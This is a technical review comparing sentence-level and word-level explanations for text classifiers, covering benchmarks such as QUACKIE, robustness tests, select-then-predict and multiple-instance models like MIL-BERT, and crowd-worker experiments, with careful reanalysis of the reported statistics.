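Rychener and colleagues built a simple sentence-based method called GUTEK to exploit both advantages. It works as follows:

1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Make altered copies, beginning with those that lack the fewest sentences, and run the classifier on each.
3. Fit a linear model to the outputs, with one weight per sentence. The weights are the importance scores.

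With five sentences and ten copies, GUTEK deletes each sentence on its own and some of the sentences in pairs. It doesn't need to weight the copies by their closeness to the original, as LIME does, because they are all close to it.

Rychener, Renard and colleagues tested GUTEK on their own benchmark, *QUACKIE* (2020). They object to judging explanations by human markings, because these record what people think a classifier should use. Their benchmark instead uses a task whose definition determines the correct explanation. The classifier receives a question and a passage and decides whether the passage contains the answer. If it does, the correct explanation is the sentence with the answer in it, because the question can't be answered without that sentence. The benchmark uses only passages that contain an answer and that the classifier judged correctly.

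QUACKIE has three measures:

- Intersection-over-union divides the number of sentences that are both selected and correct by the number that are either. When a method selects one sentence per passage, the average is simply the percentage of passages in which it picked the right one.
- Highest precision for detection is 100 divided by the rank of the correct sentence, so second place earns 50.
- The signal-to-noise ratio takes the difference between the correct sentence's score and the average of the others, squares it, and divides by the variance of the others.

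The table gives results for a RoBERTa classifier on passages from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia text. The last column gives intersection-over-union for a second classifier, built on the language model ALBERT. For LIME and plain gradients, the researchers summed the token scores in each sentence.

| Method | Intersection-over-union | Detection | Signal-to-noise | Intersection-over-union, ALBERT |
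|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 24.64 | 40.28 | 37.70 | 25.38 |
| LIME, 10 samples | 37.70 | 50.29 | 39.23 | 38.47 |
| LIME, 100 samples | 58.04 | 66.50 | 39.30 | 69.90 |
| Plain gradients | 74.74 | 79.91 | 37.29 | 91.12 |
| GUTEK, 10 samples | 88.55 | 90.75 | 39.48 | 90.53 |

With 10 samples each, GUTEK found the correct sentence more than twice as often as LIME, and it still did much better when LIME had 100. However, 10 or 100 samples are too few to determine the weights of 138 words, so these comparisons put LIME at a disadvantage. LIME uses 5,000 samples by default, which Rychener and colleagues estimated would take nearly 200 days on their hardware. A footnote to the GUTEK paper reports a fairer comparison on a random subset of the passages, where GUTEK also beat LIME with 1,000 samples.

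The benchmark also suits GUTEK unusually well. Its correct answers are sentences, so a word-based method has to convert its scores into sentence scores before they can be graded. The benchmark also treats the answer sentence as correct on the grounds that deleting it should change the prediction, and GUTEK works by deleting sentences and checking for such changes. A high score therefore shows that GUTEK finds influential sentences efficiently, but not that sentences explain a decision better than words do.

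The answer key isn't perfect either. On SQuAD, deleting the answer sentence lowered the RoBERTa classifier's probability by an average of 0.62. Each deletion either barely changed the probability or changed it by almost 1, so the classifier must have kept predicting that the answer was there in roughly 38% of passages. It may have been responding to other sentences on the same subject.

Plain gradients are a useful check because they score tokens without deleting any. On the ALBERT classifier, their summed scores found the correct sentence slightly more often than GUTEK did, even though plain gradients lack the completeness property that normally justifies adding scores. Scoring words alone therefore doesn't explain LIME's poor results. The deletions and the small number of samples are more likely causes. GUTEK still led by 14 points on the RoBERTa classifier, though, and unlike gradients,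 it needs no access to the network's internals.

GUTEK had no clear advantage on the signal-to-noise ratio. On the RoBERTa classifier it scored 39.48, almost the same as LIME's 39.23 and 39.30. On the ALBERT classifier it scored 37.37, below LIME with either number of samples and about the same as a random order. This is weak evidence against GUTEK, because random scores come within two points of every method in the table on the RoBERTa classifier. The ratio also rises when a method gives nearly equal scores to all sentences except the correct one, as LIME tends to do by setting many weights to zero. And because the formula squares the difference, scoring the correct sentence far below the others would raise the ratio as much as scoring it far above them.

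A more recent comparison found little difference between the two units. *TokenShapley* (2025) scores tokens to find the source sentences that support a language model's answer. On 1,000 questions, its top five candidates had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.417. ContextCite, which removes larger pieces of text, reached 0.412 with 256 samples and 0.329 with eight. The task is not classification, but the result suggests that a well-designed token method can match one that works with larger pieces.

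### Comparing explanations across classifiers

Another way to test reliability is to compare explanations that should agree or should differ. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) introduced two such tests for word scores. The first compares two classifiers trained in the same way on the same data, but from different random starting values in their final layers. If they make the same predictions, their explanations should be similar. The second compares a trained classifier with an untrained one, whose final layers still have random values. Their explanations should differ, though perhaps not completely, because the untrained classifier still contains the pretrained language model.

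The researchers took the top quarter of tokens from each explanation and measured their overlap as Jaccard similarity. Averaged over four datasets and four language models, SHAP's overlap was 65% between trained classifiers and 29% between trained and untrained ones. Integrated Gradients gave 56% and 50%. Plain gradients gave 68% and 69%, so training made no visible difference to their overlap.

In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues then applied both tests to sentences and added a third, running SHAP ten times on the same classifier and text. The table gives the median difference in overlap, in percentage points, between sentence scores and token scores. Each range covers four language models, and the sentence scores come from the direct method, which deletes whole sentences. Positive numbers favour sentences, except in the second test, where negative numbers do.

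| Documents | Average sentences | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained | Repeated SHAP runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10 | +5 to +22 | −17 to +14 | +62 to +67 |
| Medical abstracts | 8 | +9 to +17 | −17 to +2 | +25 to +65 |
| Wikipedia articles | 117 | −25 to −4 | −44 to −6 | +12 to +36 |

Sentence scores did better than word scores in 8 of 12 combinations when both classifiers were trained, and in 10 of 12 when one was untrained. Both exceptions in the untrained test involved RoBERTa. For film reviews and BERT, the two trained classifiers had the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of reviews, but never the same top quarter of tokens. The trained and untrained classifiers had no top sentences in common in 49% of reviews, and no top tokens in common in 8%.

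### How much overlap would chance produce?

Percentages like these depend heavily on the number of units. Zafar and colleagues did not report how often random choices would agree, so this report calculates it for an example document of eight sentences, slightly shorter than the average film review.

The top quarter of eight sentences is two sentences, and there are 28 ways to choose two from eight. If one pair is already fixed and somebody picks another at random:

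- 15 of the 28 pairs share no sentence with it, or 54%.
- 12 pairs share one sentence, or 43%.
- One pair matches it exactly, or 3.6%.

A trained and an untrained classifier have no overlap in 49% of reviews, which is about what random choices would produce. Two trained classifiers agree exactly in 53% of reviews, far above the 3.6% expected by chance, so their agreement must reflect something they share. The chance figures vary with review length, but both conclusions still hold when three sentences are chosen from twelve, where random picks share nothing 38% of the time and match exactly 0.5% of the time.

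By the same reasoning, the top quarter of a 232-word review is 58 words, and two random sets of 58 overlap by about 14% on average. In their earlier paper, Zafar and colleagues reported an overlap of 15% between trained and untrained BERT classifiers on film reviews with SHAP, so the top-scoring words overlapped about as much as random sets would. In an eight-sentence document, the median overlap by chance is zero for sentences and about 14% for words, so chance alone gives sentences an advantage of about 14 points. The largest advantage in the table for film reviews or medical abstracts is 17 points.

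In the test with two trained classifiers, sentences and tokens might have scored about the same if Zafar and colleagues had compared means instead of medians. They used medians because the sentence results were so lopsided, but the median is 100% whenever just over half the documents match exactly. With two sentences chosen out of eight, the overlap can only be 0, 33% or 100%. If 53% of documents match exactly, the mean can't exceed 69%, even if all the remaining documents share one sentence. The earlier paper gives a mean of 68% for tokens with the same dataset, language model and explanation method.

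### The reversal on long articles

Chance has less influence on the Wikipedia articles, where the top quarter is about 29 sentences and random overlap is about 14% for both sentences and words. They are therefore the fairest comparison of the three, and the only really long documents. When two trained classifiers were compared, their token explanations agreed more than their sentence explanations for all four language models, by up to 25 points. Zafar and colleagues report this reversal but don't explain it.

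For long documents, these tests don't support a general claim that sentence scores are more robust. Sentence explanations separated trained from untrained classifiers better than token explanations did, by up to 44 points on these articles, and chance can't explain that gap. But they were also more sensitive to the random differences between two equally good classifiers. In both tests, the two classifiers' sentence explanations had less in common than their token explanations.

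The results also depend on how the sentence scores are calculated. With the indirect method, which adds up SHAP's token scores, sentences again did better in 8 and 10 of the 12 combinations, but most of the gains on film reviews were smaller. With Integrated Gradients, which has to use the indirect method, sentence scores usually agreed more across two trained classifiers. But in 10 of 12 combinations they also agreed more with the untrained one, which counts against them. This result is worse than it looks, because on short documents chance alone should have favoured sentences on this test.

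### Why repeated runs agree

Sentence scores show their clearest advantage in the repeated SHAP runs, where the direct method did better in all 12 combinations. Most of this advantage comes from the number of possible selections of sentences. A ten-sentence review has 1,024 selections, and Zafar and colleagues allowed 2,068 runs of the classifier, about twice as many. Random sampling therefore has little effect, and two explanations of the same review will nearly always match. For an article with 117 sentences, they allowed 2,282 runs for 10^35 selections, and the advantage fell to between 12 and 36 points.

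The indirect method, which adds up token scores, brought no such benefit. Sentences were less stable than tokens in eight combinations, equally stable in one and more stable in three. Displaying the results by sentence therefore doesn't make a noisy calculation stable. To get repeatable sentence scores from SHAP, a developer has to compute them by deleting whole sentences, or do many more runs.

Repeatable explanations are useful to anyone who must justify a decision more than once, but they aren't necessarily faithful to the classifier. A method that always highlighted the two longest sentences would pass the repeated-run test perfectly, regardless of which sentences affected the classification.

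### What agreement between classifiers can hide

The test with two trained classifiers assumes that equal predictions call for equal explanations, but two classifiers can reach the same verdict from different words. In the invented film review, one might respond to "dull" and the other to "counting the exit signs". Their word highlights would differ, and both could be accurate. Their sentence highlights would be identical because both phrases are in the same sentence, but they wouldn't show which words each classifier used. A reader who wants to know why the film got a bad verdict has little need for that detail, but a developer looking for a faulty cue, such as "Posting" in the newsgroup example, could miss it without word highlights.

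Later research confirms that word explanations still vary with training. For each task, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of a classifier with different random seeds and compared the explanations from equally accurate copies. The explanations were almost identical when one name, "John" or "James", determined the category of a ten-word sentence. The explanations agreed less when only the absence of "John" defined the category, since there was no word to highlight. Stability also differed between scientific abstracts and press articles, which Loncour and colleagues attribute to the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary. They did not score sentences, and no later study appears to have repeated Zafar and colleagues' comparison with newer classifiers.

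Sentences can also be too coarse a unit for a deletion test. On film reviews classified by BERT, Zafar and colleagues had to delete 61% of the text when removing whole sentences before the predicted category changed, but only 15% when removing tokens. Removing tokens required less deletion in all 12 combinations. One explanation is that word scores locate the decisive evidence more precisely, while whole sentences include neutral words. The other is that scattered deletions damage the text until the classifier fails. Both probably contribute. In the earlier paper, removing tokens at random changed BERT's prediction after 58% of the text was gone, so importance scores clearly helped find the decisive words. Zafar and colleagues did not test removing sentences at random, so their results don't show how much of the 61% reflects the ranking and how much the size of the unit.

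## Can a classifier be built to decide from selected passages?

LIME, SHAP and Ob-HEx start with a trained classifier and estimate which parts of the text it used. A developer can avoid this estimation by building a classifier that first selects some passages and then decides from those alone, so that selecting the highlighted passages is part of the classification itself.

Asking a large language model to quote its evidence doesn't make it decide from those quotations alone. The model reads the whole document, so it can quote one passage while relying on another. *SAE-Audit* (2026) tested such quotations on 250 clinical-trial protocols. Two language models predicted whether each trial would be completed, estimated its sample size, and quoted up to five passages in support. For sample size, the quotations scored between 1.8 and 1.9 on a ratio that exceeds 1 when quoted passages matter more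 to the prediction than random passages of the same length. For completion, the quotations were less faithful than the explanations from a simple classifier that adds up scores for separate concepts. Quotations can be informative, but they need to be tested for each task.

### Weighting sentences by their chance of being evidence

The network that Zhang and colleagues published in 2016 was an early step towards building the choice of sentences into the classifier. It turns each sentence into an embedding and estimates the probability that the sentence supports the positive category, supports the negative category or is neutral. It learns to do this from sentences that people have marked. The document's embedding is a weighted sum:

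document = Σ (weight of sentence × embedding of sentence)

The weight is the larger of the positive and negative probabilities. A sentence with probabilities of 0.05 for positive, 0.85 for negative and 0.10 for neutral gets a weight of 0.85. A final layer then classifies the document's embedding.

On film reviews, this network was 90.4% accurate, compared with 87.1% for the same design without weights and 86.7% for a version that learned its weights from document labels alone. On four tasks judging the reliability of clinical trials, it beat the unweighted design by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. It did so with few human markings, as the trial reports averaged about 300 sentences and at least 69% of the reports had no marked sentences.

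Zhang and colleagues write that the highest-scoring sentences are, by construction, the ones the model relied on most. The design doesn't quite ensure this, because neutral sentences keep a small weight. In a 300-sentence report, 299 sentences weighted 0.03 each have a combined weight of about 9, more than ten times that of the one sentence weighted 0.85. The embeddings of those 299 sentences may largely cancel out, but they don't have to. Strout and colleagues later showed readers highlights from networks of this kind.

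### Selecting first, then predicting

Select-then-predict models replace the weights with a yes-or-no choice. In the version Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed in 2016, one network (the selector) marks each word 1 or 0. The model deletes every word marked 0, and a second network (the predictor) classifies what is left.

The two networks are hard to train together. A small change in the selector usually leaves its yes-or-no choices as they were, so there is no gradient to follow. There is also what *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) calls a "chicken and egg" dilemma: the predictor can't learn much from bad selections, and the selector gets little useful feedback from a bad predictor. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, got round both problems by training the parts separately. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

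1. Train an ordinary classifier on full documents, and use it only to score the tokens, for example by attention weights or gradients.
2. From each document, extract either the highest-scoring tokens or the unbroken stretch with the highest total, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. Train a new classifier on the extracts alone.

The table compares the F1 scores of the best variant of FRESH, the best variant of Lei's method, and a classifier that uses the full document.

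| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Checking answers against a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Findings of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

FRESH's performance fell least on film reviews, the longest texts at 728 tokens on average, and most on single sentences, where 20% of the text is about three words. Unbroken extracts, which are easier to read, did at least as well as scattered tokens on every task except news topics, where they trailed by three points.

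The classifier from step 3 receives only the extract, so the extract contains everything it used from the document. This holds even if the scores from step 1 are poor. But Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't readily explain why it selected that extract or how the classifier used it. The classifier might ignore most of a 200-word extract, and the reader couldn't tell.

The guarantee also depends on passing plain text to the predictor. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021), in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, built a network that predicts which human rights articles an applicant will claim a state has violated. It selects whole paragraphs from the facts of the case, but an earlier layer has already mixed information across paragraphs. A selected paragraph's embedding can therefore carry information from a rejected one, and the researchers say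 this has probably happened.

The best version by Chalkidis and colleagues reached an F1 of 70.5 using about 30% of the paragraphs, compared with 73.7 for a network that used them all. The rejected paragraphs alone still gave an F1 of 55.9, far above the 30.8 of a random classifier. Leakage may explain some of that score, but long cases also repeat their evidence. Making the network choose neighbouring paragraphs brought no benefit. The researchers had expected this result because each paragraph of facts makes sense by itself.

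### What the selector can hide

A more serious objection is that the selector may already have made the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. Suppose the selector has learned that "Iran" usually occurs in negative reviews and that people never mark such a word as evidence. It decides on "negative" because of "Iran", but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which then answers "negative". The selected word is all the predictor read, yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" in the review would reverse the result.

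A selector could also signal its decision through the position or number of the words it picks. To test this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict each model's output from the pattern of selected positions alone. On film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for Lei's method and 54% for FRESH, compared with 50% for random guessing. The pattern therefore carries some information about the output, though this doesn't prove that the predictor uses it.

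One proposal is to reverse the order and go back to explaining a decision after it is made. The classifier first decides from the full text, and a selector then looks for an extract that is enough on its own for the same classifier to choose the same category. The selector cannot influence the decision, so accuracy does not fall. However, the extract shows only that some of the text supports the decision, not that the classifier relied on it.

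### Reading one sentence at a time

Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, tried to get word-level evidence from classifiers of long documents. They started with Longformer, a language model that can read 4,096 tokens at once, eight times BERT's limit. They trained it on document labels only, then checked whether the words it scored highest were the ones people had marked. The documents were Zaidan's film reviews and essays by learners of English. For the essays, the label was the writer's proficiency and the evidence was the grammatical errors.

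They compared three ways to score words. The first used Longformer's own attention weights. The second added a layer that gives each token a score between 0 and 1, and trained the highest scores, a fixed share of the total, towards the document's label and the rest towards zero. The third kept that layer but replaced Longformer with RoBERTa, which read each sentence separately. The table shows F1 for matching the marked words, with F1 for classifying the documents in brackets.

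| Method | Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews | Essays (BEA 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 5.5 | 6.0 | 11.4 |
| Longformer, attention weights | 5.9 (94.4) | 5.7 (94.6) | 14.8 (94.4) |
| Longformer, trained scores | 14.1 (92.6) | 19.6 (93.9) | 19.1 (93.5) |
| RoBERTa by sentence, trained scores | 25.5 (91.9) | 27.3 (90.8) | 20.4 (89.1) |

On film reviews, Longformer's attention weights located the evidence no better than chance. Reading one sentence at a time did much better, probably because each token's embedding then contains information only from its own sentence. Longformer mixes information from the whole document into every token's embedding, so even a neutral word's embedding can contain the review's verdict. *Multidimensional Perceptron for Efficient and Explainable Long Text Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result. Letting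 BERT read an entire text before scoring its tokens left accuracy unchanged, but made the embeddings so alike that the scores no longer explained anything.

Along with this improvement, classification F1 fell by 2.6 to 3.8 points on film reviews compared with the attention version, and by 8 points, to 81.3, on a second set of essays. On those essays, the sentence method also matched the marked errors slightly less well than the trained Longformer scores did, at 21.1 against 22.2. Bujel and colleagues set out to measure plausibility, not faithfulness, and their network still uses every token to some degree, so it doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that FRESH does.

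### Training a passage classifier from document labels

Marking evidence by hand takes a lot of work. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) counts 7,191 verdicts in the training documents of *ContractNLI* (2021), a collection of contracts, but 559,215 separate decisions about whether a passage is evidence. Multiple-instance learning trains a passage classifier from the verdicts alone.

Under the standard assumption of multiple instance learning, a document is positive if at least one of its passages is positive, and otherwise negative (Raff and Holt, 2023, *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*). The classifier scores each passage and gives the document the highest of these scores. Every passage in a negative document is therefore negative, but a positive document may also contain negative passages.

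Wang and colleagues illustrate how this identifies the evidence. Suppose a positive document contains passages *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, a negative one contains *a*, *b*, *d* and *f*, and scores above zero count as positive. The highest-scoring passage in the negative document must score below zero, so *a*, *b* and *d* must too. The positive document must have a passage that scores above zero, which can only be *c*. In training, the network approaches this result gradually by raising the top score in positive documents and lowering it in negative ones.

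The classifier must use the highest passage score. Raff and Holt built artificial data to test whether a model obeys the assumption, and five popular neural designs failed. These designs combine all the passages before deciding, so they can learn to treat the absence of something as evidence for the positive category. An older, simpler design that takes the highest score passed.

### MIL-BERT

In August 2026, Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026), in *MIL-BERT*, applied this idea to documents of up to 882,343 tokens. They expect it to work where one or a few passages can support the decision, a property they call "signal locality". The main version works as follows:

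1. Cut the document into excerpts of 256 tokens, with a new excerpt starting every 64 tokens.
2. Have RoBERTa read each excerpt separately, and give the excerpt one score for every category.
3. For each category, keep the excerpt with the highest score. This becomes the document's score for the category.
4. Choose the category with the highest score.

In training, the network processes each document in two passes. The first finds the highest-scoring excerpts, and the second runs only those excerpts again and stores the intermediate results the network needs to learn. The other excerpts can't affect the maximum score, so leaving them out doesn't change the result. Memory use therefore depends on the number of categories, not the document's length, but computing time still grows with length and can approach 100 seconds for a million tokens.

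Cadigan and colleagues say that the selected excerpts are guaranteed to have the most impact on the decision. The guarantee covers sufficiency, as the deletion tests define it. RoBERTa processes each excerpt separately, so the rest of the document can't affect an excerpt's scores. If the model were given only the winning excerpts, every category would keep its score and the output would be identical.

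The guarantee doesn't cover comprehensiveness. If the best excerpt for "negative" scores 2.0 and the next best scores 1.9, deleting the best one lowers the score by only 0.1. Neighbouring excerpts share three quarters of their text, so the next best will often be nearly the same passage.

A full explanation also has to include the excerpt selected for every category, since a category can be chosen because the others scored poorly. A yes-or-no task therefore requires two excerpts, while the collection of EU laws that Cadigan and colleagues used requires up to 4,271. To predict birth years, they used a different version that passes the selected excerpts through a further layer, and its selections don't correspond directly to categories.

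An excerpt of 256 tokens is about a dozen ordinary sentences, and the guarantee doesn't cover which of them mattered. To find out, Cadigan and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients within the excerpt. In a passage that the model scored as left-leaning, the most influential words were "fossil fuel industry". An explanation within the excerpt still has to use either words or sentences, and its scores are again estimates. Cadigan and colleagues report no deletion test and no experiment with readers.

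### Accuracy against models that read more

Cadigan and colleagues tested MIL-BERT on a benchmark from *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (Park, Vyas and Shah, 2022). The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and F1 for the others.

| Classifier | Decides from | Partisan news | Newsgroup topics | EU laws | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | First 512 tokens | 92.0 | 84.8 | 73.1 | 58.2 |
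| Longformer | First 4,096 tokens | 95.7 | 83.4 | 54.5 | 56.5 |
| ToBERT | Whole document, in chunks | 89.5 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 58.2 |
| MIL-BERT | Top excerpts | 92.3 | 85.3 | 69.2 | 58.2 |

Cadigan and colleagues say MIL-BERT won on newsgroup topics, but their comparison leaves out ToBERT. Park and colleagues list a score for ToBERT but could not reproduce it. MIL-BERT did about as well as BERT given only the opening of each document, except on EU laws, where it did worse. The benchmark is a weak test of passage selection because at most 54% of the documents in each collection are longer than 512 tokens.

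MIL-BERT did better on much longer inputs. It slightly beat the previous best system at assigning trigger warnings to stories, with an F1 of 0.37 against 0.35. In predicting the political leaning of news outlets, it cut the average error from 0.32 to 0.22 on a three-point scale from left to right.

The same model was much worse at judging single articles, with an average error of 0.69 compared with 0.27 for a system trained on labeled articles. If the three leanings were equally common, always answering "centre" would give an average error of 0.67. The model can therefore label an outlet correctly without being able to label its articles, so it is risky to present any one passage as proof of bias.

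### Labels that depend on the whole document

Select-then-predict models and MIL-BERT rely on a few passages being enough to classify a document. Cadigan and colleagues' experiment with celebrities' tweets shows where this fails. The collections of tweets averaged 77,158 tokens each, and the strongest competing system used word frequencies across the whole collection. MIL-BERT was better at predicting gender (an F1 of 0.78 against 0.73) and occupation (0.55 against 0.52), but worse at birth year (0.57 against 0.62) and fame (0.43 against 0.55). A phrase like "my husband" is a strong clue to gender, whereas few single tweets show how famous somebody is. Cadigan and colleagues also suggest this explanation for the results, though they add that more tuning might have improved the birth-year result.

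Park and colleagues created a similar difficulty by joining pairs of book summaries, so that a classifier had to find evidence about both books. Longformer scored 57.8 and ToBERT 57.1, while CogLTX, a model that learns to select key sentences, scored 55.9. A simpler method, which adds random sentences to the first 512 tokens, scored 56.6 and beat CogLTX on five of the six datasets. CogLTX did have an advantage when Park and colleagues moved the key sections of EU laws to the end, scoring 70.8 against 67.3 for ToBERT and 56.5 for Longformer.

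Overall tone is a harder case. A very long review might contain fifteen mild complaints in fifteen different excerpts, each scoring 1 for "negative", and one enthusiastic passage about the photography that scores 3 for "positive". A model that takes the maximum would call the review positive, by 3 to 1, while one that adds the scores would call it negative, by 15 to 3. In Raff and Holt's tests, the simple maximum also failed when the label depended on how many relevant passages a document contained.

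Wang and colleagues' model can add scores instead of taking the maximum, but they point out that the key passage then only influences the result rather than determining it. An accurate highlight for the long review would have to include all fifteen complaints. LimitedInk, a later select-then-predict model, lets the user set how much text it selects, but a larger selection gives the reader more to check.

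When a document omits something, there is no passage a classifier can select as evidence of the omission. In *ContractNLI*, the classifier decides whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, and the dataset defines evidence only for the first two labels. A multiple-instance model can still predict the third label correctly by finding that no passage scores above zero. But its highest-scoring passage is then only the one that came closest to counting as evidence for another label, so a lawyer who wants to check the prediction has to read the whole contract.

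*AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models are also poor at noticing missing text, though they improved when placeholders marked the gaps. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check AI-written medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. When a note contained an added or altered fact, the models rated it below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time. When a fact was missing, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%.

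Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Of two such methods, the one better at finding omissions caught 36.9% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. The list can also show a reader what the note left out, because the missing fact is still in the transcript.

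## Do people judge long documents better when sentences are highlighted?

Deletion tests and repeated runs show how well an importance score describes a classifier. Finding out whether the score helps people read a document better requires an experiment with readers. Researchers have measured at least five different outcomes in such experiments, and a highlight can do well on one and badly on another.

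| Measure | What readers do | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the output | Predict which category the classifier chose | Readers can often guess right by judging the text themselves |
| Labelling the text | Choose the category, which researchers compare with the true one | Highlights from an accurate classifier can steer readers to its answer |
| Time | Answer while a clock runs | People who skim or trust the highlights are also fast |
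| Preference | Say which explanation they find better | A convincing explanation may be unfaithful |
| Spotting errors | Accept or reject the model's answer | Researchers often include more errors than the model normally makes |

### Guessing the classifier's output

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, gave crowd workers film reviews and newsgroup posts with 10 or 20 highlighted words and asked them to guess what a simple neural network had predicted. For film reviews, the guesses matched the network's prediction 52% of the time when the highlighted words were random. This rose to 80% when the words were chosen using LIME scores from 500 samples, and to 85% with 5,000 samples. When Nguyen instead scored each word by deleting it on its own, the guesses matched 87% of the time.

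This measure is most informative when the classifier is wrong, because a worker who ignores the highlights and just reads the review will guess its output wrong. When the network classified a positive review as negative, workers guessed its output correctly 36% of the time with ten random words and 78% with ten words chosen by deletion. When it correctly classified a review as positive, the figures were 65% and 93%. On one group of correctly classified newsgroup posts, random words did slightly better than chosen ones, at 66% against 65%. The workers could evidently tell the likely category from the post itself.

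Highlights can mislead readers even when they accurately show which words influenced the network. The network had learned to associate names such as "Quentin" and "Clint" with praise, and it classified one negative review as positive partly because of them. The highlights marked both names, but most workers guessed that the network had answered "negative". Nguyen tested only single words and left phrases to later work. Scores on the deletion tests correlated only moderately (at most 0.37) with the share of workers who guessed right, so computational tests can't replace experiments with readers.

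### Three groups of readers

Zafar and colleagues asked readers to label the text itself rather than guess the classifier's output. The two tasks would have been nearly the same, because their BERT classifier was right on 92% of film reviews and 94% of Wikipedia articles. They also considered correct labeling more relevant to practice, where people often label text with a model's help.

The researchers recruited crowd workers on Toloka and randomly assigned them to three groups. The control group saw no highlights, the second saw highlighted words, and the third saw highlighted sentences. The workers decided whether a film review was positive or negative, or whether a Wikipedia article was promotional or neutral. The researchers left out their medical abstracts, which would have required expert readers.

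In both highlighting groups, the highlights covered 10% of each text. The average film review has 232 words, so 10% is about 23 words, the length of an average sentence. The sentence group therefore saw roughly one highlighted sentence per review, and the researchers cut off any sentence that went over the limit. The average Wikipedia article has 2,603 words, so 10% is about 260 words, or about a dozen sentences.

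The table gives the share of correct labels and the average time for a survey of 50 texts.

| Group | Film reviews, accuracy | Film reviews, time | Wikipedia, accuracy | Wikipedia, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.87 | 2,111 s | 0.62 | 2,292 s |
| Words | 0.80 | 2,084 s | 0.61 | 3,134 s |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 2,104 s | 0.65 | 2,047 s |

On film reviews, people did best without highlights, and all three groups took about 42 seconds per review. On the Wikipedia articles, the sentence group was the most accurate and the fastest, at 41 seconds per article. The control group took 46 seconds and the word group 63.

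Nobody can read 2,603 words in 46 seconds, so if the articles in the survey were of typical length, the workers must have skimmed them. In that case, the highlights may have mainly shown them where to look, and a dozen complete sentences would do that better than 260 scattered words. Zafar and colleagues suggest another explanation, that highlights add little when the task is easy, as with the film reviews. The two collections differ in length, subject and difficulty, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

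### Is the difference between words and sentences significant?

Comparing three groups in pairs gives three chances of a false positive, so Zafar and colleagues divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by three, to 0.017. Neither comparison of words with sentences met this threshold (p = 0.03 for film reviews and 0.10 for Wikipedia articles). Zafar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that sentences lead to "significantly better human intelligibility" than words. They also write that sentence highlights significantly improved accuracy on the Wikipedia articles compared with the control group, although the overall test across all three groups found no significant difference there (p = 0.19).

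For film reviews, the overall test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.001). The largest gap was between the control group, which saw no highlights, and the word group, whose accuracy was seven points lower. A standard test on the published accuracies shows that this gap is clearly significant, but the three-point gap between the control and sentence groups is not. The best-supported result of the experiment is therefore that highlighted words made people worse at classifying film reviews.

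There is still some evidence that highlighting sentences helps people more than highlighting words. Sentence highlighting scored four points higher in both collections, and combining the two tests gives a p-value of about 0.007.

However, all of these p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat every label as independent even though each survey has 50 labels from the same worker, and a careless worker affects all of them. Zafar and colleagues report sample sizes of 2,150 labels for film reviews and 1,950 for Wikipedia articles. Workers had to label all 50 texts in a survey to get paid, so these labels come from 43 completed surveys for the reviews and 39 for the articles, or between 12 and 15 per group.

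The low accuracy on Wikipedia articles is also a reason for caution. In the full collection, 71% of the articles belong to the larger category. If the survey kept that proportion, a worker who always chose the larger category would have scored 0.71, higher than all three groups.

### How four points become a gain of over 150%

Zafar and colleagues also report that sentences increased the workers' output on Wikipedia articles by over 150% compared with words. This figure comes from the information transfer rate, which combines accuracy and speed:

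ITR = I(y_h, y) ÷ t

- *y* is the list of true labels.
- *y_h* is the list of labels the human reader gave.
- *t* is the average time per text, in seconds.
- *I* is the mutual information between the two lists, which measures how much the reader's answers reveal about the true labels.

With two equally common categories, a perfect reader supplies one bit of information per text, and a reader who guesses at random supplies none. If a reader is right with probability *p* and makes both kinds of error equally often, the formula becomes:

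I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Under these simplifying assumptions, the results for the Wikipedia articles work out as follows:

| Group | Accuracy | Bits per article | Seconds per article | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.61 | 0.035 | 62.7 | 0.00056 |
| Sentences | 0.65 | 0.066 | 40.9 | 0.00161 |

The sentence group's accuracy was 15 points above the 50% expected from guessing, and the word group's was 11 points above it. Near 50%, information grows roughly with the square of this distance, so the four-point gap multiplies the information by 1.87. The difference in time multiplies the rate by a further 1.53. Together, the two differences raise the rate by 187%. The published rates, 0.0007 for words and 0.0018 for sentences, give a gain of 157%.

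The calculation is valid, but it makes a small difference look large. Both groups provided less than a tenth of a bit of information per article. On film reviews, the same four-point gap (from 0.80 to 0.84) increases the information by only about 32%, because those readers' accuracy was much further above chance.

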